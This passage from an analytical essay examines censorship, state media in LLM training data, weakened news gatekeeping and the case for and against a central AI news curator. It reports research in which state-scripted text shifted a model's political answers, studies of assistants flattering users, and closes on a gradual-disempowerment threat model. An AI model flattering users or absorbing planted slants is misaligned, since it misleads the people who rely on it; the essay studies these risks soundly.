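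Audits report very different refusal rates because they test models on different questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused only 2.7% of Chinese-language prompts across a broad range of social issues, and that these refusals were concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics. Refusal rates also differ between companies' models. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts used to study censorship in DeepSeek's R1. By that measure, China's regulator had not yet made all domestic models behave alike.

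The practice extends beyond China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates for two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, when users asked in Russian about political figures. Some of these refusals may not be censorship, because the study also counted answers in which a model said it did not know the person.

### State media inside models built elsewhere

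A government can also influence assistants that it does not regulate, because companies train them on text from the web. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected, then searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents matched. They made up 1.64% of the total and were 41 times as numerous as the documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, about 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that blocked those sites would still take in most of the copies.

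The team gave Llama 2, an open American model, extra training on such text to see whether its answers would change. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country.

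Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had assistants judge them without being told which language each had come from. For questions about China, the judges found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For other questions they were split evenly. Across 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere, models tended to describe a country's government more favourably in the local language if its press was less free. Newer models gave similar results when the researchers repeated three of their six studies.

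This evidence would be stronger if companies disclosed their training data. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for reasons unrelated to state media, and extra training on a small model only approximates how a company builds a large one. The comparison between scripted and other articles strengthens the evidence, since both kinds covered similar events and the scripted ones had the larger effect.

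Small languages are more exposed to state influence because they have less independent text to balance what a state publishes. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state-media articles and finds that state media makes up up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, the language of a Muslim minority in western China.

Developers can filter such material out, although someone then has to decide what counts as propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a European model removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. They point out that Russian law suppresses some opinions altogether. On LGBT rights, for example, Russian-language text disproportionately reflects the state's view even when ordinary people wrote it. Filtering can remove some of that text, but the opinions people were afraid to write down would still be missing from the data.

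### Where control has failed

China's censors have not prevented protests. King and colleagues cite an estimate by the sociologist Sun Liping that the country had 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010. Most stay local, which may be enough for the censors. But news of some events spreads nationally before the censors can contain it. In February 2020, the death of Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom police had reprimanded for warning colleagues about a new virus, set off widespread grief and demands for free speech online. In November 2022, a fire in the city of Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed Covid restrictions for trapping the victims. Protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and within two weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions. The protests were probably one reason among several, since the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering.

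The calculation about roommates helps explain why these stories spread when foreign news did not. Millions of people were living under lockdown and had a reason to pass on a video of the fire. If each person tells three others and 40% of them take it in, each informed person informs 1.2 others on average, so the story keeps spreading.

Censorship can also lead people to the sources it is meant to block. Chen and Yang cite research by Hobbs and Roberts on the sudden blocking of Instagram in September 2014. Many users got tools to evade the block because they wanted their photographs back, then used the same tools to visit other blocked sites, such as Twitter, for the first time.

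The most serious failure is that censors can deceive their own government. During the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that Mao Zedong began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. No independent newspaper could contradict them, and the state kept taking grain from starving villages. Tens of millions of people died. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that the lack of a free press misled the government as well as the public. Officials also lied because they feared punishment, so censorship was not the only cause.

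*Why Information Refuses to Be Controlled* (Bateman and Wanless, 2025) discusses the older example of Charles I of England, who tried to control his religious opponents' pamphlets. He also sent the nobles back to their estates, although they had been his main source of news about the country. Alicia Wanless, who studies the history of information conflicts, thinks attempts at control often do more harm than good. Examples like this cannot show how often control fails, because the failures of fallen kings are easier to find than censorship that worked unnoticed.

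Rulers who understand the danger have a reason to tolerate some criticism. Liu and colleagues cite several studies arguing that complaints help an authoritarian government find corrupt officials and failed policies. This would also explain why the censors of 2011 left so much criticism online.

### Which failures better AI would remove

AI would help most with speed and volume. If software blocked half of the messages about the fire in the earlier example, each informed person would inform 0.6 others instead of 1.2, and the chain would die out after reaching two or three people for each one who knew at the start. The software therefore would not have to catch everything. The blocking might still come late, because officials first have to decide whether a fire in one city is a national danger, and reading messages faster doesn't settle that question. AI also cannot delete conversations between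 neighbours.

AI that interprets posts better would remove some of the advantage of indirect speech. A model could learn within hours that a blank sheet of paper had become a protest sign. It would then have to distinguish protesters from people selling stationery, and strict enforcement would annoy many users with no interest in politics. Protesters can easily invent new symbols, so they could evade the censors for a few hours at a time, which may be long enough to gather a crowd.

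AI could also reduce the demand for evasion. A government that can remove individual political posts has less need to block an entire service such as Instagram, so fewer people would look for ways around censorship. An AI assistant that answers all but the censored questions well gives its users even less reason to look elsewhere. But better filtering of domestic posts would not affect people who already want foreign news. The state would have to detect the tools they use to reach it or punish people for using them.

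No censor, human or AI, can hide what people experience. Families under lockdown knew they could not leave their homes, and workers know when a factory has stopped paying them. But a curator can still keep them from learning that the same thing is happening in other cities, or persuade them that someone else is to blame.

It is less clear whether AI would keep a government from misleading itself. Liu and colleagues argue that a model which refuses to help with criticism, as well as with organising, gives rulers less information than the older system did. Rulers would learn less from public debate, but a company could record the refused requests and report them to the state. An LLM could also summarise every complaint for officials before deleting it, so in principle the government could stay informed about complaints the public never saw.

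People who expect the state to read their messages stop writing what they think, and better analysis can't recover opinions they never expressed. Officials could also control what the summaries say about their own districts. And if the summaries came from domestic models, those models would have been trained on censored text. Pan and Xu note that protests and similar events are largely missing from Chinese training data. A ruler who asked such a model about unrest might mistake an answer shaped by his own censorship for independent evidence, much as people in the formal models do with an echo.

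### Curation with police behind it

Findings from China do not apply directly to a company that runs a popular assistant. King and colleagues could not measure the effects of arrests, threats or self-censorship, which they expect to be the most important influences missing from their data. The Chinese state can fine or close websites that disobey, jail writers and block foreign competitors, none of which a private owner can do, however much control he has over one platform.

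China enforces censorship with police and a closed network, and its people have few legal alternatives, so in one respect it is a favorable case for central control. Even so, censored information gets through, and a few months of incentives changed what students read and believed. A company whose users can switch to a rival in seconds should find it harder than the Chinese state does to hide a well-known fact.

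But Chinese censorship does not depend only on police. The students in Beijing ignored foreign news even when it was free, and fear does not seem to have been the main reason. People in open societies also don't read most of what is available to them, and they may trust an assistant they chose more than a newspaper they know the state controls. Chen and Yang's experiment cannot separate ordinary lack of interest from the effects of growing up behind the firewall. To do that, researchers could offer students in a country without censorship the same incentives to read unfamiliar foreign news and see whether the habit lasts as long.

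## Has weaker gatekeeping made shared understanding fragile?

Editors in most democracies were losing control over publishing while China's government was tightening its own. Many people who want AI to curate the news start from that loss, arguing that editors used to supply most of the facts a society shared, that feeds don't, and that agreement on those facts now breaks down easily. The argument has five steps, and each needs its own evidence.

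| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing became almost free | Many more people reach an audience without an editor | Editors still decide most of what people see |
| Editors lost their hold | Audiences and trust move away from newsrooms | The move began before the internet, or happened only in some countries |
| Feeds rewarded engagement | Ranking favours posts that provoke reactions | Chronological feeds contain just as many of them |
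| People came to rely on different sources | The news diets of political groups overlap less | Most people still use the same few outlets |
| Common facts became easier to break | Agreement on facts falls, or false claims reach more people | People agree on facts about as much as they used to |

Hardly anyone disputes that publishing became cheap, and the experiments and audits on Twitter and X found that engagement-based ranking favours hostile posts and shows people less news. The other three steps are more doubtful.

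### Where people get their news, and whether they trust it

On a typical evening in the 1960s, about 90% of American viewers watched a newscast from one of three networks. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that by 2025, 54% of Americans got news from social media and video platforms in a given week, 50% from television and 48% from news websites and apps. These figures total much more than 100%, so many people use several kinds of source. Newsrooms also produce much of the news that people see on social media.

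AI assistants are still a minor source of news. The share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10%, according to figures from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 cited in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Of active users, 44% trust AI-generated news, but only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes this group as small but growing. More people come across AI summaries without looking for them. In a six-country survey the institute published in 2025, 54% had seen an AI-written answer to a search in the past week, while 6% had used a chatbot for news.

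In Gallup polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 28% in 2025. The 2025 share was 51% among Democrats and 8% among Republicans. But overall trust had already dropped to 50% by 2005, the year before Facebook introduced its News Feed, so feeds could not have caused the first half of the decline.

Trust also varies widely between countries that use the same platforms. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 67% of people in Finland trusted most news most of the time, compared with 22% in Hungary. The average across all 48 markets had stayed at 40% for three years. Feeds may still have lowered trust, but they can't explain the 45-point gap between two countries that both have them.

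### Divided audiences that still have editors

In the United States, strongly partisan news diets are more common on television than online, where editors have the least control. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, found that by their measure about 17% of Americans had such a diet on television and about 4% had one online. If weak gatekeeping had split the audience, the split should be widest online. Editors decide what cable news channels show, so part of the division comes from gatekeepers who each serve one side.

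International comparisons also count against the internet as a simple explanation. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) tracked hostility between parties in twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. It grew fastest in the United States and fell in six of the other countries, although the internet spread in all of them. However, the study measured feelings, and two parties can dislike each other intensely while agreeing about what happened.

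### How far people disagree about facts

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of Americans said that most Republican and Democratic voters could not agree even on basic facts. The two groups do disagree on some facts. In a CNN poll in August 2023, 69% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents said that Joe Biden had not legitimately won enough votes to win the presidency in 2020.

That question is unusual. In *A Gap in Our Understanding?*, Roush and Sood (2023) compared how many people in each party knew the right answer to 187 factual questions from 47 surveys. The average gap was 6.5 percentage points, so if half of one party knew a fact, about 43% or 44% of the other typically did too.

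Some of the disagreement may also come from people showing support for their side rather than reporting what they believe. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered people small payments for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The payments closed most of the gap between the parties. Respondents who changed their answers when paid had either already known the right answer or been guessing.

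Ignorance is more common than false belief. In *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?* (2024), Angelucci and Prat gave about 15,000 Americans a series of quizzes on telling true political news stories from invented ones. Shown one of each, 47% confidently picked the true story, 3% confidently picked the false one, and the rest were unsure. Income, education and age made more difference to the answers than whether a story suited the reader's party.

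None of these studies shows a decline over time, which the last step of the argument requires. The closest comparison is from Pew, which in 2007 repeated questions it had asked in 1989, before cable news and the internet changed how Americans followed events. The share who could name the vice-president fell from 74% to 69%, and Pew concluded that the public's knowledge had changed little overall. But 2007 was early in the history of feeds, and naming the vice-president is easier than judging whether a video is real.

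Partisans in the United States give more similar answers than they expect of each other, so misjudging what others accept seems to be a bigger problem there than actual disagreement. Someone who believes that the other side rejects every basic fact has little reason to begin an argument with evidence. Feeds could add to this misjudgment by showing people the most hostile members of the other side, even if they don't change what people know about the facts.

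### The fears of 272 experts

Specialists in AI risk expect the situation to get worse. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

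One of the risks was "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", described as highly personalised, AI-generated misinformation that shows people only what fits their existing beliefs. Each expert chose up to three risks that worried them most, and 21.6% chose this one, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had picked three at random. Nearly as many experts chose it as chose the centralisation of power in the hands of a few people or companies (23.5%).

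The panel also gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. On the study's scale, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or a "global breakdown of truth and trust". Two experts who gave the same probability may therefore have had very different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms they placed on the same level may not be equally bad.

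In written comments explaining the experts' numbers, one expert counted deaths during the Covid pandemic, trade wars and the war in Ukraine among the harms of conflicting views of reality. Most of those harms would exist without AI, so this expert's estimate attributes to AI all the harm done by disagreement. An expert commenting on the related risk of false information thought the additional damage was limited, because people already know little and believe misleading things they see on television.

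These are judgements about the future, and the study didn't measure whether people had fewer facts in common. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and they rated severity only for the risks they said they knew well. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record did. The panel's view is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it can't replace a survey of what the public believes.

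### How much false news people see

Browsing records suggest that most people see little false news. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) tracked the browsing of a sample of Americans in the last weeks of the campaign. About 44% visited at least one untrustworthy site, but such sites made up only about 6% of the news they read. The fifth of the sample with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits to these sites.

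The concentration was even greater on Twitter. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched accounts to voter records and found that 1% of these users received 80% of the exposures to fake news sources. In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) included television and estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. That would be about 43 seconds a day for someone who spends eight hours a day with media.

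The 14 million views of fake images of Maduro's capture look less overwhelming on this scale. If 200 million people used X on each of those two days and saw 25 posts a day, that makes 10 billion views, and about one in 700 was of the seven items NewsGuard had identified. The true share of fakes was higher, because NewsGuard didn't find all of them.

These studies have a serious limitation. Researchers usually counted a story as false if it came from a website on a list of unreliable publishers, which leaves out misleading stories from respectable ones. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated that posts which made Covid vaccines look dangerous, but which fact-checkers had not flagged, reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. One of the most widely viewed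 was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who had died two weeks after his injection. The story was accurate and had passed through an editor. Stronger gatekeeping against falsehood would not have stopped it, because a gatekeeper would have had to hold back a true story because of its effect.

A false story that few people see can also do harm if it reaches influential people. One that convinces a few thousand activists, or a president, may matter more than one that a million people see and forget.

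### Views that gatekeepers had kept out

Dan Williams thinks the argument from lost gatekeepers is wrong about what social media did. In his account, which the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarises, social media helped populists more by showing voters that many others held views editors had kept out of print, and by making it easier for them to organise, than by spreading fake news. He says these views include xenophobia, conspiracy theories and quack science.

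If he is right, such beliefs should have been common before social media existed, and some were. In 1976, 72% of Americans trusted the media, yet 81% told Gallup that more than one person was behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy, although the official inquiry had concluded that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. By 2023, the share who believed in a conspiracy had fallen to 65%. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) compared surveys from several countries, some of them decades apart, and found very little evidence of a general rise.

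Editors had also kept out some things that were true. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, compared regions of 116 countries as mobile internet reached them at different times. People's approval of their government fell where the internet arrived uncensored, and it fell further where the traditional media were censored. In regions with mobile internet, revelations of real corruption made people see their government as more corrupt. In Europe, populist parties gained votes. Weaker gatekeeping therefore helped people learn about their rulers, and it also helped parties that many experts consider dangerous.

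Williams's account suggests that the agreement of the 1960s was partly an illusion, since people who disagreed with the newscasts had few ways of finding one another. Its loss still matters, because people act differently once they know that others share their view, as China's censors seem to have understood. Social media revealed existing opinions but also changed some, as when X's algorithm moved its users' views within seven weeks.

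### Whether AI reverses the trend

In March 2026 Williams argued that LLMs would push in the opposite direction. He calls social media a democratising technology and LLMs a "technocratising" one, in a passage that Roper quotes. According to Hvylya, he builds on Dylan Matthews's argument that LLMs bring people's pictures of reality closer together. On social media people perform for an audience whose quick reactions reward division and negativity, whereas companies build AI assistants to give accurate, balanced answers in line with expert opinion. Williams compares this with the American journalist Walter Lippmann's proposal a century ago for "intelligence bureaus" that would gather facts scientifically and explain them to the public (Hvylya). He claims only a shift at the margin.

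A few weeks later John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reached a similar conclusion. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes his argument that the printing press and TikTok let more people publish and amplified radical voices, while radio and television were expensive to enter and favoured elites. He expects chatbots to resemble radio and television.

His evidence comes from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views and habits. It can show whether users of one medium think differently from users of another. But because most respondents are new each time, it can't show whether a chatbot changed anyone's mind or whether people who already trusted experts were the first to use one. To find out, researchers could give randomly chosen people an assistant for a year and compare their factual beliefs with those of a control group.

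The history of radio also suggests that technology matters less than Burn-Murdoch's grouping implies. A Language Log reader pointed out that American radio served many minority tastes because stations were cheap to run, while British law gave the BBC a monopoly until the 1970s. Both countries had the same technology, but they had different rules about who could own a station, and those rules made the difference.

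One objection to the optimistic view is that its benchmark is agreement with experts, which, as Williams concedes, is different from being right. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization wrongly announced on Twitter that Covid-19 was not airborne. An assistant that followed the leading health authority would have repeated this to all its users, and those who relied on it would have been less likely to come across the scientists who disagreed. On other questions, such as how many immigrants a country should admit, experts can describe the consequences but have no special authority over the choice.

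The comparison with social media is also incomplete, because assistants replace other sources too. Suppose, with invented figures, that newspapers get 90% of facts right, assistants 80% and feeds 60%. Switching to an assistant then raises accuracy by 20 points for someone who gives up a feed but lowers it by 10 for someone who gives up a newspaper. If two-thirds of the time people spend with assistants used to go to newspapers and one-third to feeds, the gains and losses cancel out across the public. Surveys of chatbot use rarely cover what people stopped reading.

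Ownership is a separate problem. Readers commenting on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, predicted that owners would slip political slants or advertising into answers. One thought the ease of switching would protect paying customers but expected free versions to get worse. These are opinions, though Grok's altered instructions in 2025 showed that political slants are a realistic concern. So far the owners have not all favored the same side, since two leading models recommended opposite parties in the October 2026 election audit.

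An assistant may also tell people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five assistants adjusted their answers to match views users had expressed. They did so partly because they were trained on human ratings, and people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users too much. Companies have commercial reasons to make assistants both accurate and agreeable, and Williams's prediction depends on the reason for accuracy being stronger.

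If LLMs favored flattery over accuracy, each user would get a more articulate version of her own opinions that nobody else would see. If all LLMs favored accuracy, people might converge so closely that they stopped noticing shared mistakes. Williams accepts that LLMs could reduce the variety of views in this way, and the formal models of feedback between people and AI describe how it might happen.

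### Three kinds of fragility

People who call shared understanding fragile may mean that people disagree widely, that they agree only shallowly, or that their agreement depends on one source that could fail. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, wide disagreement might call for a common source, but people who already depend on one source need more of them.

People disagree widely about a few politically charged facts, such as who won the 2020 US election. Such disagreement can endanger a democracy, because a losing side that denies the result may refuse to hand over power. On most factual questions, however, American partisans differ by a few points, and there is little evidence that the gap is generally wider in other countries.

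The evidence is strongest that agreement is shallow. Half of the people who took Angelucci and Prat's quizzes could not confidently tell a true story from an invented one, and a single AI summary shifted attitudes in the search experiment. People who hold a belief loosely may give it up when a confident source contradicts it. But Pew's comparison suggests that public knowledge was about as thin in 1989, when editors had much more power. Weaker gatekeeping probably gave more people the chance to exploit this weakness, but there is little sign that it created it.

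Dependence on one source was a greater danger under strong gatekeeping. In August 1964 the US government announced that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin for a second time. The networks and leading newspapers relied on the official account, and within three days Congress authorised the use of force, with only two votes against. The second attack had almost certainly not happened. Americans agreed that it had, but their agreement did not protect them from error, because almost all of it rested on the word of the same officials.

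Today's audience has more sources than that, so this kind of failure is less likely for a widely reported event. AI could make it more likely again if assistants replaced those sources or all drew on the same few of them. Only 4% of users regularly click through to the original reports, so few would notice that several competing assistants were relying on the same source.

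## Arguments for and against a central curator

In August 1964, newsrooms across the United States repeated the same false report because they all relied on the same officials. If separate sources can fail together, a society might do better with one very good curator than with many mediocre ones. Writers rarely defend that proposal outright, but several have defended parts of it.

### The case for one curator

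The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, quotes his conclusion that people with too many sources need to allocate their attention efficiently. By Simon's test, a new information system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out.

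A central curator could read everything and show each person twenty items. It would also save duplicated work, because it could check each claim once and give everyone the result. If 50 million adults each spend ten minutes a day working out which posts to believe, they spend about 8.3 million hours in total, roughly what a million people work in a day.

Every feed has some order, so some curation is unavoidable. Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Many large platforms rank by predicted engagement, but an audit of Twitter found that users preferred the political tweets in a chronological feed to those chosen by Twitter's algorithm. A central curator could aim for accuracy and importance instead of engagement, especially if it didn't depend on advertising.

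A central curator might also correct mistakes faster than rival outlets can. When a newspaper prints a correction, many readers of the original story never see it, and they may not read the rival paper that exposed the error. The curator would have a record of who read the false version, so it could put the correction at the top of their feeds within minutes.

Another argument for a single curator over several good ones is that shared understanding requires people to know what others know. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that viewers of a Super Bowl advert learn about a product and also know that millions of others have just heard of it. A front page that everyone reads would do the same for news. Ten accurate curators could inform everyone of a flood and still leave people unsure whether their neighbours had heard. But a single curator would lose this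 advantage if it wrote a different summary for each person.

Researchers at Google share some of these hopes. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that well-calibrated AI agents could improve individual judgement and collective decisions. They expect such agents to act as journalists, archivists and teachers, but they have many agents in mind rather than one central curator. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) come closer to a single system, though they write about government offices rather than news. One of their options is a vast AI that would do a bureaucracy's work "effectively, efficiently, and dispassionately" (quoted in an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute). Bullock and his colleagues accept that such a state could be harder to understand and leave people less free.

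### Mistakes that hide their own evidence

John Stuart Mill made the classic objection in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong. He anticipated the reply that governments have to act on beliefs that may be false. He agreed, but thought we may rely on a belief only because others have been free to refute it and have failed. People who prevent others from trying to refute a belief therefore lose their reason for confidence in it, even if it is true.

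In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts which claimed that people had made the Covid virus. It stopped in May, after scientists and journalists had argued publicly that a laboratory origin deserved a proper investigation. The origin is still disputed. Facebook could learn that it had been too confident in banning the claim because its critics published elsewhere. If it had curated everything, it might have removed their arguments under the same rule.

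A defender can answer that ranking is milder than silencing, and that engineers can build a curator that is open to refutation. Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to be falsifiable, with technical records of where claims came from. A curator could also keep demoted posts available and publish every decision to demote one. That would help, but demoting a post can hide it almost as well as deleting it, as the experiment with hostile posts on X showed. A refutation also needs an audience, and if the curator's ranking determines that audience, whatever caused the original mistake will probably also cause the curator to rank the refutation low.

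Mill also worried that people hold even true beliefs as "dead dogma" when nobody challenges them. An LLM could supply the challenge by arguing the other side on request, much as Mill recommended imagining opponents if none existed. But he also thought people needed to hear opposing arguments from someone who believed them, not only from their own teachers. An LLM that argues every side wouldn't meet that need, because the same source would be presenting both the accepted view and the objections to it.

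### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is about economic planning, but its argument also applies to news. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. No planner can gather it all before it goes out of date. Hayek thought prices make gathering it unnecessary. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises, and people worldwide use less tin without knowing why the price rose.

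AI weakens this objection more than it weakens Mill's. Farrell and Shalizi, who are sceptical of grand claims about AI, concede that LLMs can go "a remarkable way" towards combining information scattered through a large organisation, such as paperwork in a Nebraska field office and statistics gathered in Florida. A curator also has an easier job than a planner, because it only needs to get an engineer's warning about a bridge to the people who can repair it, and doesn't need to know how to do the repair itself.

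The curator would still have to recognise that the warning mattered. Statistical models achieve good average performance partly by doing worse in rare cases, and Farrell and Shalizi quote the political scientist Daniel Berliner's argument that AI is poorly suited to spotting what is new. Suppose 100,000 people comment on a planned railway and 12 mention the same crack in a tunnel. An LLM summarising the main themes could describe the other 99,988 comments correctly and leave out the most important fact. Telling the LLM to look for unusual comments would help, but most unusual comments are mistaken or irrelevant, and identifying the exceptions may take local knowledge.

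Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, points out that AI systems learn from the past, while democratic debate often brings out knowledge and preferences that people had never expressed. A central curator could relay that debate, but couldn't replace it by summarizing what people said before.

### Questions with no neutral answer

Suppose a tax change costs a million people 20 dollars each, and a factory closure costs 2,000 people 10,000 dollars each. Each totals 20 million dollars. Which story should lead the news depends on how much weight severe losses deserve compared with widespread ones, and more facts won't settle that. Farrell and Shalizi make this point about bureaucracies, quoting the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". Software can find the best order for the stories only after somebody has chosen the weights.

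People disadvantaged by a technical standard can find it hard to challenge. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Drawing on the historian William Cronon, Farrell and Shalizi describe how grain elevator owners bought grain from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain to lift it into a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. People whose concerns a curator ranked low could have the same difficulty.

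Defenders can fairly reply that newspapers have no neutral standard either, and that many questions, such as when the polls close, have a right answer. A curator could also let each user set the weights, or the public could vote on them. Personal weights would meet the objection but remove the common front page, a main reason for having a single curator. A vote would keep the page common, but people who cared most about the factory would see the majority's priorities every day and have no competing source to turn to.

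A vote might not settle who decides, because a government that runs its curator on a private company's model also takes on the values the company trained into it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this "normative centralization", because authority moves from elected officials to the model's developers.

### Removing whoever is in charge

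Whoever sets the curator's aims also gains influence over the process that could remove him, because voters would judge his record from news that his system selected. Polling voters on whether they still approved of the curator wouldn't solve the problem, because the curator would have helped shape their answers. Wihbey warns of the same circularity in aligning AI with human values once AI has shaped those values.

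British radio history offers evidence for both sides. The BBC had a monopoly on broadcasting in July 1945, yet voters voted out Winston Churchill's government in a landslide. But ministers did not run the BBC day to day, and voters also had newspapers. During the general strike of May 1926, when most newspapers could not print normally, the BBC kept the leader of the opposition, Ramsay MacDonald, off the air. Ministers could have taken over the BBC but did not need to. Its head, John Reith, wrote in his diary that the government knew it could trust the BBC not to be really impartial.

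With a single curator, anyone who wants to control the news has only one target. Suppose that p, the chance each year that someone who will abuse the curator gains control of it, is 1%. Suppose also that r, the public's chance each year of getting it back, is 20%. In the long run, the share of time it spends in the wrong hands is:

p / (p + r) = 0.01 / 0.21 ≈ 5%

If control of the news reduced r to 1%, the share would rise to 50%. If r fell to zero, the chance of permanent abuse within a century would be 63%. A society considering a central curator therefore has to ask both how likely capture is and how it would recover.

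A defender might say that one system is easier to protect because auditors can concentrate on it. Having many outlets does not guarantee protection. In November 2018, the owners of more than 400 Hungarian media outlets gave those outlets to one foundation run by allies of Viktor Orbán, the prime minister at the time. But independent outlets outside the foundation kept publishing, and a country with a single curator would have no such outlets.

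### One curator or ten

Suppose that everyone relies on one curator, which is wrong about 5% of questions. It misleads everyone 5% of the time. Now suppose that ten curators each serve a tenth of the public, and that each is wrong 10% of the time. They mislead an average of 10% of people, twice as many. But to mislead a majority, at least six of them have to be wrong about the same question. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is:

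P(majority misled) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 10, ≈ 0.00015

Here k is the number of curators that are wrong, and C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick them from the ten. The result is 0.015%, or about one question in 6,800. The single curator misleads a majority on one question in 20.

Ten curators produce much less agreement. All ten are right on only 35% of questions (0.9¹⁰), so on the other 65% at least a tenth of the public believes something false. With the single curator, everyone agrees on the truth 95% of the time. People who mainly fear a divided public have reason to prefer one curator, while those who mainly fear a disastrous shared mistake, such as going to war over an attack that never happened, have reason to prefer ten.

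The advantage of ten curators depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose they all repeat a common source on a share c of questions, and that this source is wrong 10% of the time. On the remaining questions they err independently. Then:

P(majority misled) = 0.1 × c + 0.00015 × (1 − c)

| Share of questions with a common source (c) | Chance that a majority is misled |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.015% |
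| 1% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% |

If the ten curators share a common source for just 1% of questions, they are nearly eight times as likely to mislead a majority of people. If they share one for 50% of questions, they mislead a majority as often as the single curator does, and they still mislead twice as many people on average. Shared training data has the same effect when it leads models to the same false answer.

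In this model, c is the correlation between any two curators' errors, so auditors could estimate it by asking pairs of assistants the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 LLMs and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The 60% isn't an estimate of c, because it leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong. But this overlap suggests that ten assistants could offer much less protection than ten independent ones.

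The calculation also leaves out how long errors last. Suppose a single curator's errors last 30 days because nobody else exposes them, while competing curators expose one another's errors after 3 days. For each question, the average person then spends 1.5 days believing something false under the single curator (0.05 × 30) and 0.3 days under the ten competing curators (0.1 × 3). With these error rates, the single curator does better only if its errors last less than twice as long as those of the competing curators. The case for a single curator therefore depends heavily on it correcting its own errors quickly, which Mill's objection gives reason to doubt.

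### Culture that no longer needs people

The argument so far assumes that people can eventually replace a curator that fails. Writers on the long-term future have suggested several ways people could lose that ability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over society without a coup or a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

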